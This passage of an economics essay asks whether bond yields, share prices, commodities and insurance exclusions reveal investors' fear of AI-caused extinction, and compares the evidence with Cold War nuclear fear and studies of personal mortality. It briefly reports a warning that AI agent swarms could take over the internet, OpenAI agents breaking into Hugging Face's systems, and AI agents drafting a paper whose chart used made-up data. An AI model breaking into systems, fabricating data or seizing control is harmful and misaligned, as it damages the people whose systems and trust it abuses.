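Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which seems to contradict the main result of the 2026 version. Mixing open and closed models may explain this too. In his data, when the forecast moved earlier, yields fell more around closed releases and rose very slightly more around open ones, so the effects would partly cancel when he combined the two groups. He calls these estimates extremely imprecise.

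Fear of extinction could explain why yields rose around open releases if investors thought open models were more dangerous. Some people do think so, because a company cannot repair or withdraw a model once others have copied it. Yudkowsky has called making such models public "sheer catastrophe". But TIPS yields rose by only 7 to 9 basis points. Ordinary yields rose more because expected inflation also rose, and fear of extinction cannot explain that additional rise. Björkegren suggests that open models might lead a wider range of firms to borrow and invest, which would also raise interest rates. Most of the open models were also less capable than the best closed ones, so their releases seem less likely to have changed investors' beliefs about extinction.

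### Who buys safe bonds

Several economists have proposed explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields without making investors expect slower growth or a lower risk of extinction. One is Maresca's 2026 model, in which AI enriches shareholders and leaves the buyers of safe bonds worse off. In the model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6 per cent to over 20 per cent, according to the abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution.

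If the releases had made shareholders richer, share prices might have risen around them, but Andrews and Farboodi found no such pattern in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares. This is weak evidence against Maresca's model, because a higher required return on shares would hold down their prices even as expected profits rose. The size of the fall in yields is a bigger problem, because yields fall only slightly in the model and it is hard to see how it could explain repeated falls of about 10 basis points.

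Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, emphasises saving by the rich. AI shifts income towards owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income than other people do. In an earlier version of the paper, this extra saving lowers the return that investors require, which supports further investment in AI. Unlike Maresca's explanation, this one is compatible with rising consumption for most people, and Caballero expects wages to end up higher.

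In Caballero's revised version, optimism about AI first increases investment and raises real interest rates, which end up lower only once the economy has accumulated much more capital. Good news about AI should therefore raise short-term real yields and lower distant ones. Around the faster releases, however, TIPS yields fell at all maturities, and most at the shortest. The data fit his earlier version better, unless investors think the high-capital economy is already close.

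Fear of a survivable catastrophe could also lower yields. Andrews and Farboodi mention this possibility and cite Chen's model of AI shares. If the disaster would halve everyone's consumption and bonds would still pay in full, a rise of 0.098 percentage points in its yearly probability would lower the safe rate by the same amount (with σ at 1). Under a model in which investors fear only extinction, the same fall in the rate would imply an equal drop in the yearly probability of extinction.

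A disaster that halved consumption would bankrupt many companies, so investors who feared it more would demand a larger extra yield for holding corporate bonds instead of Treasuries. That extra yield fell slightly around the faster releases, though the drop could be due to chance. It rose around the slower releases, when Treasury yields barely changed. Neither result fits a growing fear of a survivable AI disaster, though AI news could also change particular companies' prospects for other reasons.

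### Public finances

Good news about growth might also make the US government a safer borrower. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Hanno Lustig with Kung and Paron, April 2026) starts from estimates by the Congressional Budget Office. If productivity growth were a tenth of a percentage point lower each year for a decade, tax revenue would fall by $572 billion, but mandatory spending, such as pensions and health care, would fall by only $43 billion. When growth is higher, the government collects much more and spends only a little more, so lenders can be more confident that it will repay them in money that keeps its value.

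Lustig, Kung and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4 per cent. They say Treasury yields would then fall by about 70 basis points, though a note at the end of their post gives 101. They also find that the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over a fifteen-day window around the releases in the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's study. On their figures, an extra 0.01 percentage points of growth would be enough to produce this fall. A fall of roughly this size could therefore mean that expected growth dropped by about 0.05 percentage points or that it rose by about 0.01, depending on which model is right.

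This account has some support from outside the event study. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors pay less for the safety of Treasury bonds than they used to, and that the bonds lose value on bad budget news. If investors worry about the public finances, good news about growth could reassure them. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* estimates that about half the fall in long-term yields around AI releases came from a decline in the extra return investors want for holding long bonds. PIMCO, which manages bond funds, attributes the fall partly to better public finances and partly to people saving more as a precaution.

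Andrews and Farboodi looked for direct evidence that AI news had made a US default less likely. They used credit default swaps, contracts that pay the holder if a borrower fails to repay, which should have become cheaper if default risk had fallen. The price of five-year contracts mostly stayed close to its average for random dates, although five-year Treasury yields fell. They also reasoned that if only the government had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened around the faster releases, but it did not.

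These tests are better at ruling out a fear of outright default than a fear of inflation. A government that borrows in its own currency can let prices rise and repay its debts in money that buys less, and credit default swaps do not cover that loss. Lustig, Kung and Paron attribute 39 of the 101 points in their scenario to lower expected inflation. Yet around faster releases, expected inflation fell clearly only at the longest maturities, while TIPS yields, which already exclude most inflation risk, fell strongly. Better public finances could therefore explain part of the fall in yields, but there is little evidence that they explain all of it.

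Borrowing by AI companies should instead raise yields. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, expect data centres to need large and lasting loans, many in the form of long-term corporate bonds. These bonds compete with Treasuries for investors' money. Kitco reported in *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) that such borrowing was one reason Treasury yields were higher in early June than at the start of the year. It may help explain why yields have risen over longer periods, but it cannot explain why they fall around releases.

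### News about capability and news about danger

Researchers can't properly test any of these explanations as they apply to extinction risk using release dates alone, because a new model mainly shows what AI can do. Extinction risk depends on how likely very powerful AI is to arrive and how likely people are to lose control of it if it does.

Suppose investors see a 50 per cent chance that such AI arrives within twenty years, and a 10 per cent chance that it then kills everyone, for a total risk of 5 per cent. An impressive new model raises the chance of arrival to 60 per cent. If investors learn nothing about control, the total risk rises to 6 per cent. But if the model is also easier to control than they expected, they might lower the 10 per cent figure to 8 per cent, and the total would fall to 4.8 per cent. In both cases, the release would count as "faster" based on Metaculus forecasts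 of when AI will reach a certain level.

The fall in yields around faster releases therefore does not show that investors became less afraid of extinction or that they ignored the danger. They might have become more afraid while also expecting slower growth in their own consumption, which might have lowered yields more than the fear raised them.

A more direct study would choose dates on which people learned something about the danger itself, such as a serious failure to control an AI system or strong evidence that a safety method works. It could sort these dates by changes in forecasts of catastrophe instead of forecasts of AI's arrival. There would be far fewer such dates than model releases, and some would be close together, like the warnings from AI researchers and executives in September 2026. News of danger might also lead investors to expect stricter regulation and slower growth. Lower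 growth expectations would push yields down while greater fear of extinction pushed them up, so even a large increase in fear could leave yields unchanged.

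## Shares, commodities and insurance

Unlike the fixed payments on a Treasury bond, a chipmaker's profits, the rent on a field and the claims on an insurance policy all depend on what AI does. News about AI can therefore change both the payments investors expect from these assets and how much they value those payments, and an observer sees only the combined effect on the price.

### Four effects on a share price

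A simple way to value a share is to divide next year's dividend by the difference between the discount rate (the yearly return that investors require) and the dividend's yearly growth rate. If a share will pay $4 next year, investors require 7 per cent and the dividend grows by 3 per cent a year, the share is worth $4 ÷ 0.04, or $100. The discount rate is the safe interest rate plus an extra return for bearing risk.

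AI could raise the company's profits, which would make the share worth more. Faster growth across the economy could also raise interest rates, which would make distant profits worth less today. The profits might go to somebody else, such as a private company whose shares the public cannot buy or a regime that confiscates property. If AI kills everyone, the share is worth nothing. The table shows these effects on the $100 share when σ is 1.

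| What investors come to expect | Discount rate | Dividend growth | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | 7% | 3% | $100 |
| This company's profits grow 1 point faster | 7% | 4% | $133 |
| All profits and everyone's consumption grow 1 point faster | 8% | 4% | $100 |
| A 1% chance each year that somebody else takes the profits for good | 8% | 3% | $80 |
| A 1% chance each year of extinction | 8% | 3% | $80 |
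| A 1% chance each year of extinction, and this company's profits grow 1 point faster | 8% | 4% | $100 |

A yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent lowers the share price by a fifth, slightly more than it lowers the price of a twenty-year bond, because much of a share's value comes from profits decades away. But one extra percentage point of profit growth is enough to offset the fall. Three of the rows give a price of $100, though the beliefs behind them range from indifference to serious alarm. For the same reason, we can learn little about extinction beliefs from the lack of any consistent movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around AI model releases.

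Share prices can also fall because investors fear AI for reasons unrelated to human survival. Early in 2026, investors sold shares in software, accounting and legal services companies. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* traces the sales partly to a widely read post by Citrini Research, which described how AI could destroy the business models of many established firms. Citrini called the post a scenario, not a forecast.

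### AI shares as insurance

Fear of AI can raise the price of AI shares. In Chen's model, investors buy them as partial insurance against a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity that makes the economy richer but the typical household poorer. Total consumption rises by half, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes a quarter less than before. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 per cent. Their dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends grow by only a fifth, so AI shares pay out most when the household is short of money.

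In the model, founders and early investors hold much of the most valuable AI equity, which the household cannot buy. Listed AI shares are the only protection available to it, so they trade at a premium. If the household could buy the private stakes too, most of this premium would disappear. If the model is right, Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should have slightly reduced the premium on other AI shares.

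The table shows how many times its yearly dividend a share costs in the model.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that a singularity kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Extinction risk lowers both ratios, but the one for AI shares more, because those shares have an advantage only in singularities that people survive. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 0.5 per cent, the gap between the ratios shrinks from 4.4 to 3.2 when a fifth of singularities cause extinction.

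An observer could not infer a belief about extinction from these ratios. A belief in a 0.8 per cent yearly chance of a singularity, with a one-in-five chance that it kills everyone, gives ratios of 17.4 and 11.4. Chen's equations give almost the same ratios, 17.2 and 11.5, for a 0.6 per cent yearly chance with no risk of extinction. The first belief implies a 1.6 per cent chance of extinction within ten years, while the second implies none. Real share prices are far too noisy to distinguish the two beliefs.

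The paper's comparison with real prices is loose. It notes that the NASDAQ index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50 per cent more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but acknowledges that faster earnings growth explains part of this and that the S&P 500 also contains many AI companies.

The way the paper was produced also calls for some caution. AI agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model planned, wrote and checked it in a repeating loop, using 25 tests that Chen had written. He picked the best of five drafts, ran the loop for 36 rounds, stopped while some tests were still failing, and corrected a few errors by hand. The checking agents found in the first round that the opening chart used made-up data, and in the fourth that it still did. Chen says that a proposition about when households would want to block AI is wrong as written, partly because of a flaw in his specification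 that the agents missed.

The price ratios follow from the model's equations and don't depend on that proposition. But the model's inputs include how much a singularity would reduce household consumption and increase AI companies' dividends, which nobody has measured. The model is therefore useful for showing that high AI share prices are compatible with fear, but much less useful for estimating how much fear there is.

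### What a volatility index captures

Another approach is to identify days when many AI companies' shares move unusually far, instead of studying the level of share prices. *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (Campos-Martins, 2024) applied it to 15 US-listed companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Tesla, from March 2004 to March 2024.

For each company, she removed the part of the day's return that she could predict from the wider market, the previous day's return and the group's average. She divided the remainder by the share's usual volatility at that time and squared the result. When many of these squares are large on the same day, the index records a common shock. To isolate shocks specific to AI, she also estimated and removed the shocks that hit every sector of the American market.

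The index uses squared values, so it treats rises and falls alike. An index of danger should not respond to good news as it does to bad news. The largest AI-specific shock came on 22 April 2016, when the shares rose by an average of 1.6 per cent and the S&P 500 barely moved. Nine of the 20 largest shocks came on days when the shares as a group rose.

The index also doesn't closely follow the companies that matter most to AI. Nvidia's shares were almost insensitive to the AI-specific shocks, and Salesforce's and Tesla's were completely insensitive, while IBM's and Cisco's were the most exposed. Campos-Martins calls the zero values surprising and says the method may need refining. She matched some of the largest shocks to events such as the release of OpenAI's GPT-3 model in July 2020, but had difficulty finding news for many of the dates. Several of those dates fall in weeks when large companies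 publish quarterly results, which may explain the shocks more simply.

Volatility may also depend on how many people are paying attention. Polat, Cepni and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revolution and Crash Risks in Technology Stocks*, link uncertainty about AI to the risk of crashes in technology shares, and attribute the link to investors' attention and fear of missing out. If so, volatility could jump after an AI scare without anyone changing their estimate of the danger.

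### Land, metals and gold

Land seems a natural thing to own if AI makes almost everything else plentiful, because AI cannot easily produce more of it. If a field will earn $300 in rent next year, the rent grows by 2 per cent a year and buyers require a return of 5 per cent, the field is worth $10,000. If an AI boom raises the required return to 6 per cent but also raises rent growth to 3.5 per cent, because people spend more of their new wealth on land, the price rises to $12,000. Without the boom, a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent would lower the price from $10,000 to $7,500. A buyer who expected both the boom and the extinction risk would pay about $8,600.

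Extinction risk affects land more than most assets because land lasts indefinitely and its owner may wait decades for most of the return. But the scarcity argument is also uncertain, because AI might improve crops or make it easier to build upwards, which would slow the growth of rents.

Owners of oil and metal deposits can sell now or wait. If the owner of an oil field can earn 2 per cent a year by selling a barrel and lending out the money, she will leave it in the ground only if she expects the oil price to rise at least that fast. When fear of extinction raises the interest rate to 3 per cent, some owners who would have waited sell now, and today's price falls. The same reasoning applies to copper, but builders of data centres also need copper, so optimism about AI could raise its price while fear of extinction lowered it. A steady copper price might therefore mean that both beliefs were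 weak, or that both were strong and their effects cancelled out.

Gold pays no rent or dividend, and investors hold it largely because they expect to sell it later. In a survivable catastrophe there may be many eager buyers, since gold keeps its value even if banks close or a government stops paying its debts, but extinction would leave no buyers. Investors who came to fear a banking collapse caused by AI would therefore bid up the price of gold, while those who came to fear extinction would have no reason to buy it and, if interest rates rose, some reason to sell. A rise in the gold price after alarming AI news would be evidence that investors fear a disaster with survivors, but not that they fear extinction.

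### What insurers refuse to cover

Insurance premiums come closest to pricing harm directly, but many insurers prefer not to quote them for AI. The Economist column in the Hindustan Times reported that the Insurance Services Office, which provides standard terms for the industry, had released a template earlier in 2026 that excludes damage caused by generative AI from a wide range of claims. Several big insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude such risks. A few start-ups hoped to sell this cover, but they were tiny compared with the need. Even ordinary physical damage to data centres was hard to insure.

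Besides the lack of evidence that the columnist pointed to, insurers face the problem that AI could fail for many customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it will pay about 100 of them in a typical year, and almost never more than 130. If all the customers rely on the same AI model, and it fails for everyone or for no one, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that all 10,000 will claim, costing the insurer $10 billion. The average yearly cost is $100 million in both cases, but only a very large insurer could survive a $10 billion bill in one year.

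The exclusions are therefore good evidence that insurers take lesser harms from AI seriously, or at least that they feel unable to estimate them. They contain no information about extinction, which an insurer does not need to exclude because nobody would be left to make a claim. An insurer that refuses to cover a risk also sets no premium for it, so the exclusions give no probability even for the harms they mention. The start-ups' premiums might eventually provide one, although they would include a mark-up like the one in hurricane bonds.

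### From ordinary disasters to the extreme tail

Hanson's attempt on Overcoming Bias to extend the prices of moderate disasters to much larger ones used the model that Pindyck and Wang (2013) published in *The Economic and Policy Consequences of Catastrophes*. It gives the chance of at least one sudden shock that destroys more than a fraction L of all capital within T years as

1 − exp[−λT(1 − L)^α]

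Here λ (lambda) is the average number of shocks a year, and α (alpha) determines how quickly shocks become rarer as they get larger. From American data for 1947 to 2008, Pindyck and Wang estimated a λ of 0.734, or about one shock every 16 months, and an α of 23.17. They noted that Barro and Jin (2009) had found a much lower α from actual falls in consumption (6.27) and output (6.86).

The choice of α barely changes the chance of small losses but greatly changes the chance of large ones. The table gives the chance of at least one such shock in 200 years, with λ at 0.734.

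| Capital destroyed | α = 23.17 | α = 6.27 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 1.6 in 100,000 | 85% |
| More than 80% | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.6% |
| More than 95% | 1 in 10 thousand trillion trillion | 1 in a million |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The second estimate is about 55,000 times the first for losses above 50 per cent, and about 650 billion times the first for losses above 80 per cent. The data contain no losses of either size that could show which α is right.

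The 85 per cent figure is also flawed because Hanson replaced α but kept the original λ, which does not fit the new α. With an α of 6.27, the average shock destroys about 14 per cent of capital instead of 4 per cent. A λ of 0.734 would mean that such a shock arrives every 16 months, which did not happen in the United States after 1947.

A more consistent calculation keeps Pindyck and Wang's estimate of 1.7 per cent a year for losses of 15 per cent or more, and uses the lower α only for the relative frequency of larger losses. That estimate is a reasonable starting point because Barro's count of twentieth-century disasters gave the same yearly figure for falls in output of that size. The chance of losing more than half of all capital within 200 years is then about 11 per cent, and the chance of losing more than 95 per cent is about 1 in 15 million.

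No version of the calculation can measure a belief in extinction. When L is 1, the term (1 − L)^α is zero for any positive α, so the formula gives total destruction a probability of zero whatever investors think. The data end in 2008, so the fitted values also cannot reflect anything investors have learned about AI since then. Hanson invites people who disagree to buy options that pay off in huge disasters, but these options, like Cowen's put options, pay only if the owner survives.

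### The markets on 14 September 2026

Monday 14 September 2026 was the first trading day after Amodei, backed by Altman and Musk, called for slower AI development. AP's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* reports that Amodei cited the risk that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the entire internet.

The main index of American chipmakers fell 5.9 per cent that day and Nvidia fell 3.4 per cent, according to *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike rose 15 per cent to a record high, and its competitor Palo Alto Networks rose 13 per cent, according to Exame's *A aposta de US$ 1 trilhão da IA enfrenta seu primeiro teste* (2026). Gold was down 0.8 per cent by early afternoon in New York. The S&P 500 lost only 0.48 per cent,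 and more of its shares rose than fell.

Most analysts attributed the fall in chipmakers' shares to the prospect of fewer data centres, and therefore fewer chip sales. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, that if progress slowed, the big technology companies would stop building and collect the profits from what they already had. That would explain why shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which buy large numbers of chips, rose by 1.4 to 2 per cent that morning. Luria doubted that a slowdown was coming, since no company had announced a halt to training. In Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026), Matt Maley of Miller Tabak said it made sense for investors to lose enthusiasm if the returns on AI would arrive later, while Max Kettner of HSBC called the fears "overblown".

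At the same time, oil prices jumped after attacks on Saudi energy facilities, the ten-year Treasury yield briefly passed 5 per cent, and traders saw a 90 per cent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate that week. Sinha (2026), in *Gold falls to over one-month low*, attributed the drop in gold to oil, inflation figures and the expected rate rise, and did not mention AI.

| Price movement | Explanation without extinction | Would greater fear of extinction have the same effect? |
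|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers fell 5.9% | Fewer data centres, or higher interest rates | Yes |
| Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose in the morning | Less spending on chips and buildings | No |
| Adobe, ServiceNow and Workday rose 4 to 7.4% | Less competition from AI companies, after earlier falls | No |
| CrowdStrike rose 15% | More demand for protection against AI-run attacks | No |
| SoftBank, a large OpenAI investor, fell 10.7% in Tokyo | Slower AI progress, and Altman's remark that OpenAI would probably not list its shares until 2027 | Yes |
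| Gold fell 0.8% | An expected rate rise and a stronger dollar | Yes, if interest rates rose |
| The ten-year Treasury yield touched 5% | Oil, inflation and government borrowing | Yes |

The rise in CrowdStrike's shares is the clearest sign that investors took some of the warning seriously. Amodei's essay described how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Exame reported that investors expected more such attacks and more spending on defence. But CrowdStrike can profit from a rise in hacking only if its customers survive. Its shares cost nearly 200 times its forecast earnings for the next year, according to the column in the Hindustan Times, so most of their value must come from profits many years away. Buyers who feared extinction as much as hacking would have had good reason to pay less.

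The size of the fall in chipmakers' shares is not strong evidence of a special reaction either, because chip shares also fell sharply on two days that did not follow a prominent warning about human survival. The Star's *Wall St falls on chip selloff, AI spending fears* (2026) attributed a 7.9 per cent fall in the same index on 23 June to investors' worries about AI companies' borrowing and higher interest rates. On 5 November, Nvidia was down 8.3 per cent and the S&P 500 down 3.2 per cent by late morning. The Korea Times' *AI chip stocks drag Wall Street toward worst day* (2026) attributed this to borrowing costs and to election results that made government limits on data centres more likely.

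A general increase in the fear of extinction should have lowered nearly all share prices together. If the yearly hazard rate rose by 0.1 percentage points and nothing else changed, the $100 share in the first example would lose about 2.4 per cent of its value. On the same assumption, the S&P 500's fall of 0.48 per cent would correspond to an increase of only 0.02 percentage points, or an extra 0.2 per cent chance of extinction over ten years. But the oil price and the expected rate rise probably also pushed shares down that day, in which case fear of extinction would account for even less of the fall. Hopes of lower spending on data centres, however, pushed up the shares of some large companies, which could have offset the effect of a larger increase in fear.

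It is not even clear whether investors should have become more or less afraid. They learned that the heads of three leading AI companies considered the danger serious, which should have raised their estimate of the risk, but also that the same people were willing to slow down, which should have lowered it. An investor who gave the two equal weight could have learned a lot about extinction risk over that weekend and still had no reason to trade on Monday.

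## Evidence from nuclear war fears and personal mortality

Nobody measured how much investors feared extinction before and after Amodei's call for slower development, so there is no way to check whether that fear moved share prices on 14 September 2026. Researchers can make this kind of check for some older dangers. During the Cold War, pollsters asked people how likely they thought a world war was. Economists have also studied people who learned that they would probably live longer, or die sooner, than they had expected.

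In theory, people who expect a shorter future save less, and interest rates rise when enough people save less. Inferring a fear of extinction from bond yields depends on both effects, but most of the evidence concerns only the effect of fear on saving.

### Saving during the Cold War

In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) added a measure of the nuclear threat to a standard equation for the American private saving rate. One measure was the "doomsday clock", on which the editors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists show, in minutes before midnight, how close they think the world is to nuclear war. Another was an index of press coverage of nuclear war. On every measure he tried, saving was much lower when the threat was greater, though he did not regard the tests as conclusive.

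The clock is a crude measure. *Armageddon and the Stock Market* (Burdekin and Siklos, 2022) lists it at two minutes to midnight in 1953, seven in 1960 and twelve in 1963. It therefore did not move during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when nuclear war probably came closest. Because the clock changes only every few years, its movements can also coincide by chance with other slow changes that affect saving, such as the aging of the population.

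Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?*, used the clock and a long series of opinion polls about the likelihood of nuclear war. They found that expectations of war reduced saving in much, but not all, of the period from 1948 to 1993.

Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared 19 OECD countries using surveys from 1981 to 1984, which avoids relying on one country's history. Holding other influences on saving constant, he found that the net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 points higher.

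That effect is too large to believe. If only the extra tenth of the population changed its behaviour, and those people had average incomes, each would have to reduce saving by 41 per cent of income. The estimate also fits the United States in the 1980s badly. At the end of 1983, 52 per cent of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50 per cent, and by 1989 only 29 per cent thought so. On Slemrod's estimate, the saving rate should have risen by more than 9 percentage points, but American households saved a smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983. Other influences might have hidden a small effect of fear, but are unlikely to have hidden one that large. Because the estimate is based on only 19 countries, it may partly reflect some other difference between countries where fear of war was more common and those where it was less common.

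The Gallup figures come from *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1993), which compared individuals instead of countries or years. It used telephone surveys from April and October 1990, with 431 respondents. People who expressed more fear of nuclear war were more likely to be spending more than they earned instead of saving. Their saving had also changed for the worse, and they planned to save less relative to their current saving. These differences remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. However, Iraq invaded Kuwait and an American recession began between the two surveys, so some respondents may have become more afraid and shorter of money at the same time.

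Chow and colleagues report some of these results with the opposite sign in their 2023 draft. They write that Americans who thought nuclear war more likely in 1990 saved more, and that American saving over time was positively correlated with both the polls and the clock. The original papers report that greater fear was associated with lower saving in every case. The mistake about the clock may come from its units, since more minutes to midnight mean less danger. A positive correlation between saving and minutes therefore means that saving falls as danger rises, as the theory predicts.

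Fear of nuclear war was associated with low saving in several kinds of Cold War data, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Many people also expected a nuclear war to leave survivors, unlike human extinction. Someone who expects to survive may save more as a precaution, or save less because she expects the war to destroy her house and her bank.

### The Cuban Missile Crisis

On the evening of 22 October 1962, President Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The next day the Dow Jones average of leading American shares fell by 10.54 points, or slightly less than 2 per cent, which Time reported was its biggest drop in four months. Gold reached its highest price of the year in London, and speculators who expected shortages pushed up the futures prices of sugar, grain, copper, rubber and cotton. Those speculators were preparing for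 a war that would leave survivors, since shortages raise prices only if people are alive to buy the goods.

The crisis ended on 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Burdekin and Siklos compared American, Canadian and Mexican share prices in this period, copying the Canadian and Mexican figures by hand from newspapers. American shares had fallen further on several days in May and June, and Canadian shares had eleven worse days between 1960 and 1965. Mexican shares rose on 23 October. After allowing for changes in volatility, Burdekin and Siklos estimate that American returns were almost 0.4 percentage points a day lower than usual during the crisis, or about 3.4 per cent in total over its nine trading days.

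They found a stronger pattern on the worst 1 per cent of trading days, when a one-unit rise in their measure of American uncertainty was associated with returns 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points lower in all three countries. They conclude that the crisis made uncertainty more damaging to share prices, but this result is weak evidence about nuclear fear. The worst 1 per cent of their 559 American trading days amounts to only five or six days, and the falls of May and June were larger than the one on 23 October. Their measure of uncertainty is also odd. It is the kurtosis of three days' returns, meant to show how common extreme values are, but the usual formula gives the same answer for any three different numbers, so they must have used a variant.

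The falls may have been small because investors were not very afraid. According to FEE's *Can You Short the Apocalypse?* (2017), the economist Lars Christensen noted that the S&P 500 hardly changed over the thirteen days, and thought investors had understood that neither side would start a war that would destroy both. Burdekin and Siklos also think that investors saw little chance of a nuclear exchange. They cite polls in which 59 per cent of Americans considered Cuba a threat to world peace but only 5 per cent saw a danger of war. But the 5 per cent figure dates from February 1963, almost four months after the crisis ended, so it does not measure what people feared in October.

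Investors might also have been calm because they did not know how bad the situation was. Until the day of Kennedy's speech, newspapers mostly reported diplomacy and the Soviet claim that the weapons were defensive. Even the American government thought there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were 43,000, and did not know that those troops had tactical nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. The risk was therefore probably higher than any investor could have worked out.

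Alternatively, investors may have been afraid but had no reason to sell. Burdekin and Siklos point out that a bet on a collapse would probably have paid off only if the bettor died. Econlib (2017) argued, much as Hanson did, that a disaster destroying everything need not change the value of shares relative to other assets such as cash. But people can spend cash before the disaster, and if they had wanted to do so, a 7 per cent chance of extinction should still have lowered share prices by 7 per cent. However, a family can do little with its life savings in a week, and few people may have tried to spend theirs.

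The risk of a war with survivors could also have left share prices unchanged. If a war halved the payments on shares but made each remaining dollar matter twice as much to its owner, the two effects would cancel, and shares would be worth as much with a high chance of war as with none. If a dollar mattered no more than before, a 14 per cent chance of the same war would lower share prices by 7 per cent.

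Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, found better evidence that investors took the danger into account. Shares fell more for American companies headquartered in places that security experts and the public thought more exposed to a nuclear attack. A general panic alone would not explain this difference, since it could hurt companies almost anywhere.

This method can detect only fear of a war with survivors. A 2 per cent chance of a war that destroys New York but spares Denver lowers the value of a New York company by about 2 per cent and that of a Denver company by much less. A 2 per cent chance of extinction lowers both by 2 per cent, so their relative values don't change. Finer's evidence fits surveys from the time, in which investors generally believed that the United States could recover from a nuclear war.

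Finer also used a model to compare survey responses with how far the whole market fell, and concluded that investors underreacted to the risk of nuclear war. If he is right, someone who inferred investors' beliefs from share prices would have underestimated their fear, even though they expected to still own something after a war. The conclusion depends on his assumptions about how much a war would destroy and how much survivors would value what remained.

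Just before the German conquests of the Second World War, the main French and Polish share indices had fallen by less than 25 per cent from their earlier peaks, according to a study by Bialkowski and Ronn that Burdekin and Siklos cite. An investor who foresaw the fall of France could have sold her shares and lived to spend the money, unlike one who foresaw human extinction. A small price fall can therefore come from a failure of foresight as well as from the impossibility of collecting on a bet. The small falls in France and Poland might also have been reasonable, since a company can outlive its country's independence.

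### People who expect to live longer or die sooner

An individual's chance of dying is easier to study than humanity's, because it differs between people and sometimes changes for reasons unrelated to money. Chow and colleagues summarise several such studies. In one of the two from Malawi, Baranov and Kohler (2018) used the fact that a new AIDS treatment reached different places at different times. When the treatment increased people's life expectancy, they saved more and spent more on education.

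The treatment may also have made people healthier and better able to earn, which would let them save more whatever they thought about the future. Ciancio and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by changing only beliefs. Their experiment gave more accurate information to Malawians who were too pessimistic about how long they would live. Those who came to expect longer lives invested more in farming and livestock. This is the clearest evidence that beliefs about survival can change how much people save.

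Huntington's disease is an inherited disorder that lowers life expectancy to about 60. A genetic test can reveal it long before symptoms appear. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that people who learned earlier that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Education pays off over decades, so the result fits the theory. But the disease also disables people for years before it kills them, which by itself reduces the value of a degree, whereas extinction by AI need not involve a long illness.

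Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found in US survey data that people who were pessimistic about their survival saved a smaller share of their income. The difference remained after the study controlled for risk attitudes, cognitive ability and socioeconomic circumstances. This is only a correlation, and illness could explain part of it, because sick people have good reason to expect shorter lives and medical bills use up their savings.

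These results could understate the response to a fear of extinction, because a farmer in Malawi who expects to die young can still leave a cow to her children. She also can't gain much by borrowing, since a lender who expects her to die can refuse the loan or claim the cow from her estate.

However, people may respond more strongly to personal danger than to AI risk because it is more definite. A genetic test gives a clear answer about one's own body, and many Malawians had seen relatives die of AIDS. Someone who says in a survey that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone may have no comparable experience. Most people in these studies were also not the wealthy investors whose beliefs most influence bond prices.

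### From less saving to higher interest rates

Suppose one farmer in a village learns that she has a year to live. She can sell her cow to a neighbour at the usual price and spend the money. If the whole village learns that everybody on Earth has a year to live, all the farmers want to sell and nobody wants to buy. The price of a cow falls until some farmers would rather keep theirs, which means the return on waiting has risen. Studies of personal mortality show what the single farmer does, but they cannot show how far the price would fall if everyone shared her belief.

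How much a new fear raises interest rates and reduces saving depends on how saving and investment respond to those rates. Suppose the fear reduces the amount that people want to save by 4 per cent of national income, and each percentage-point rise in the interest rate leads people to save 1 per cent of income more and companies to invest 1 per cent of income less. The rate then rises by 2 points, and saving falls by 2 per cent of income. If companies instead invest 3 per cent of income less for each point, the rate rises by only 1 point, and saving falls by 3 per cent of income.

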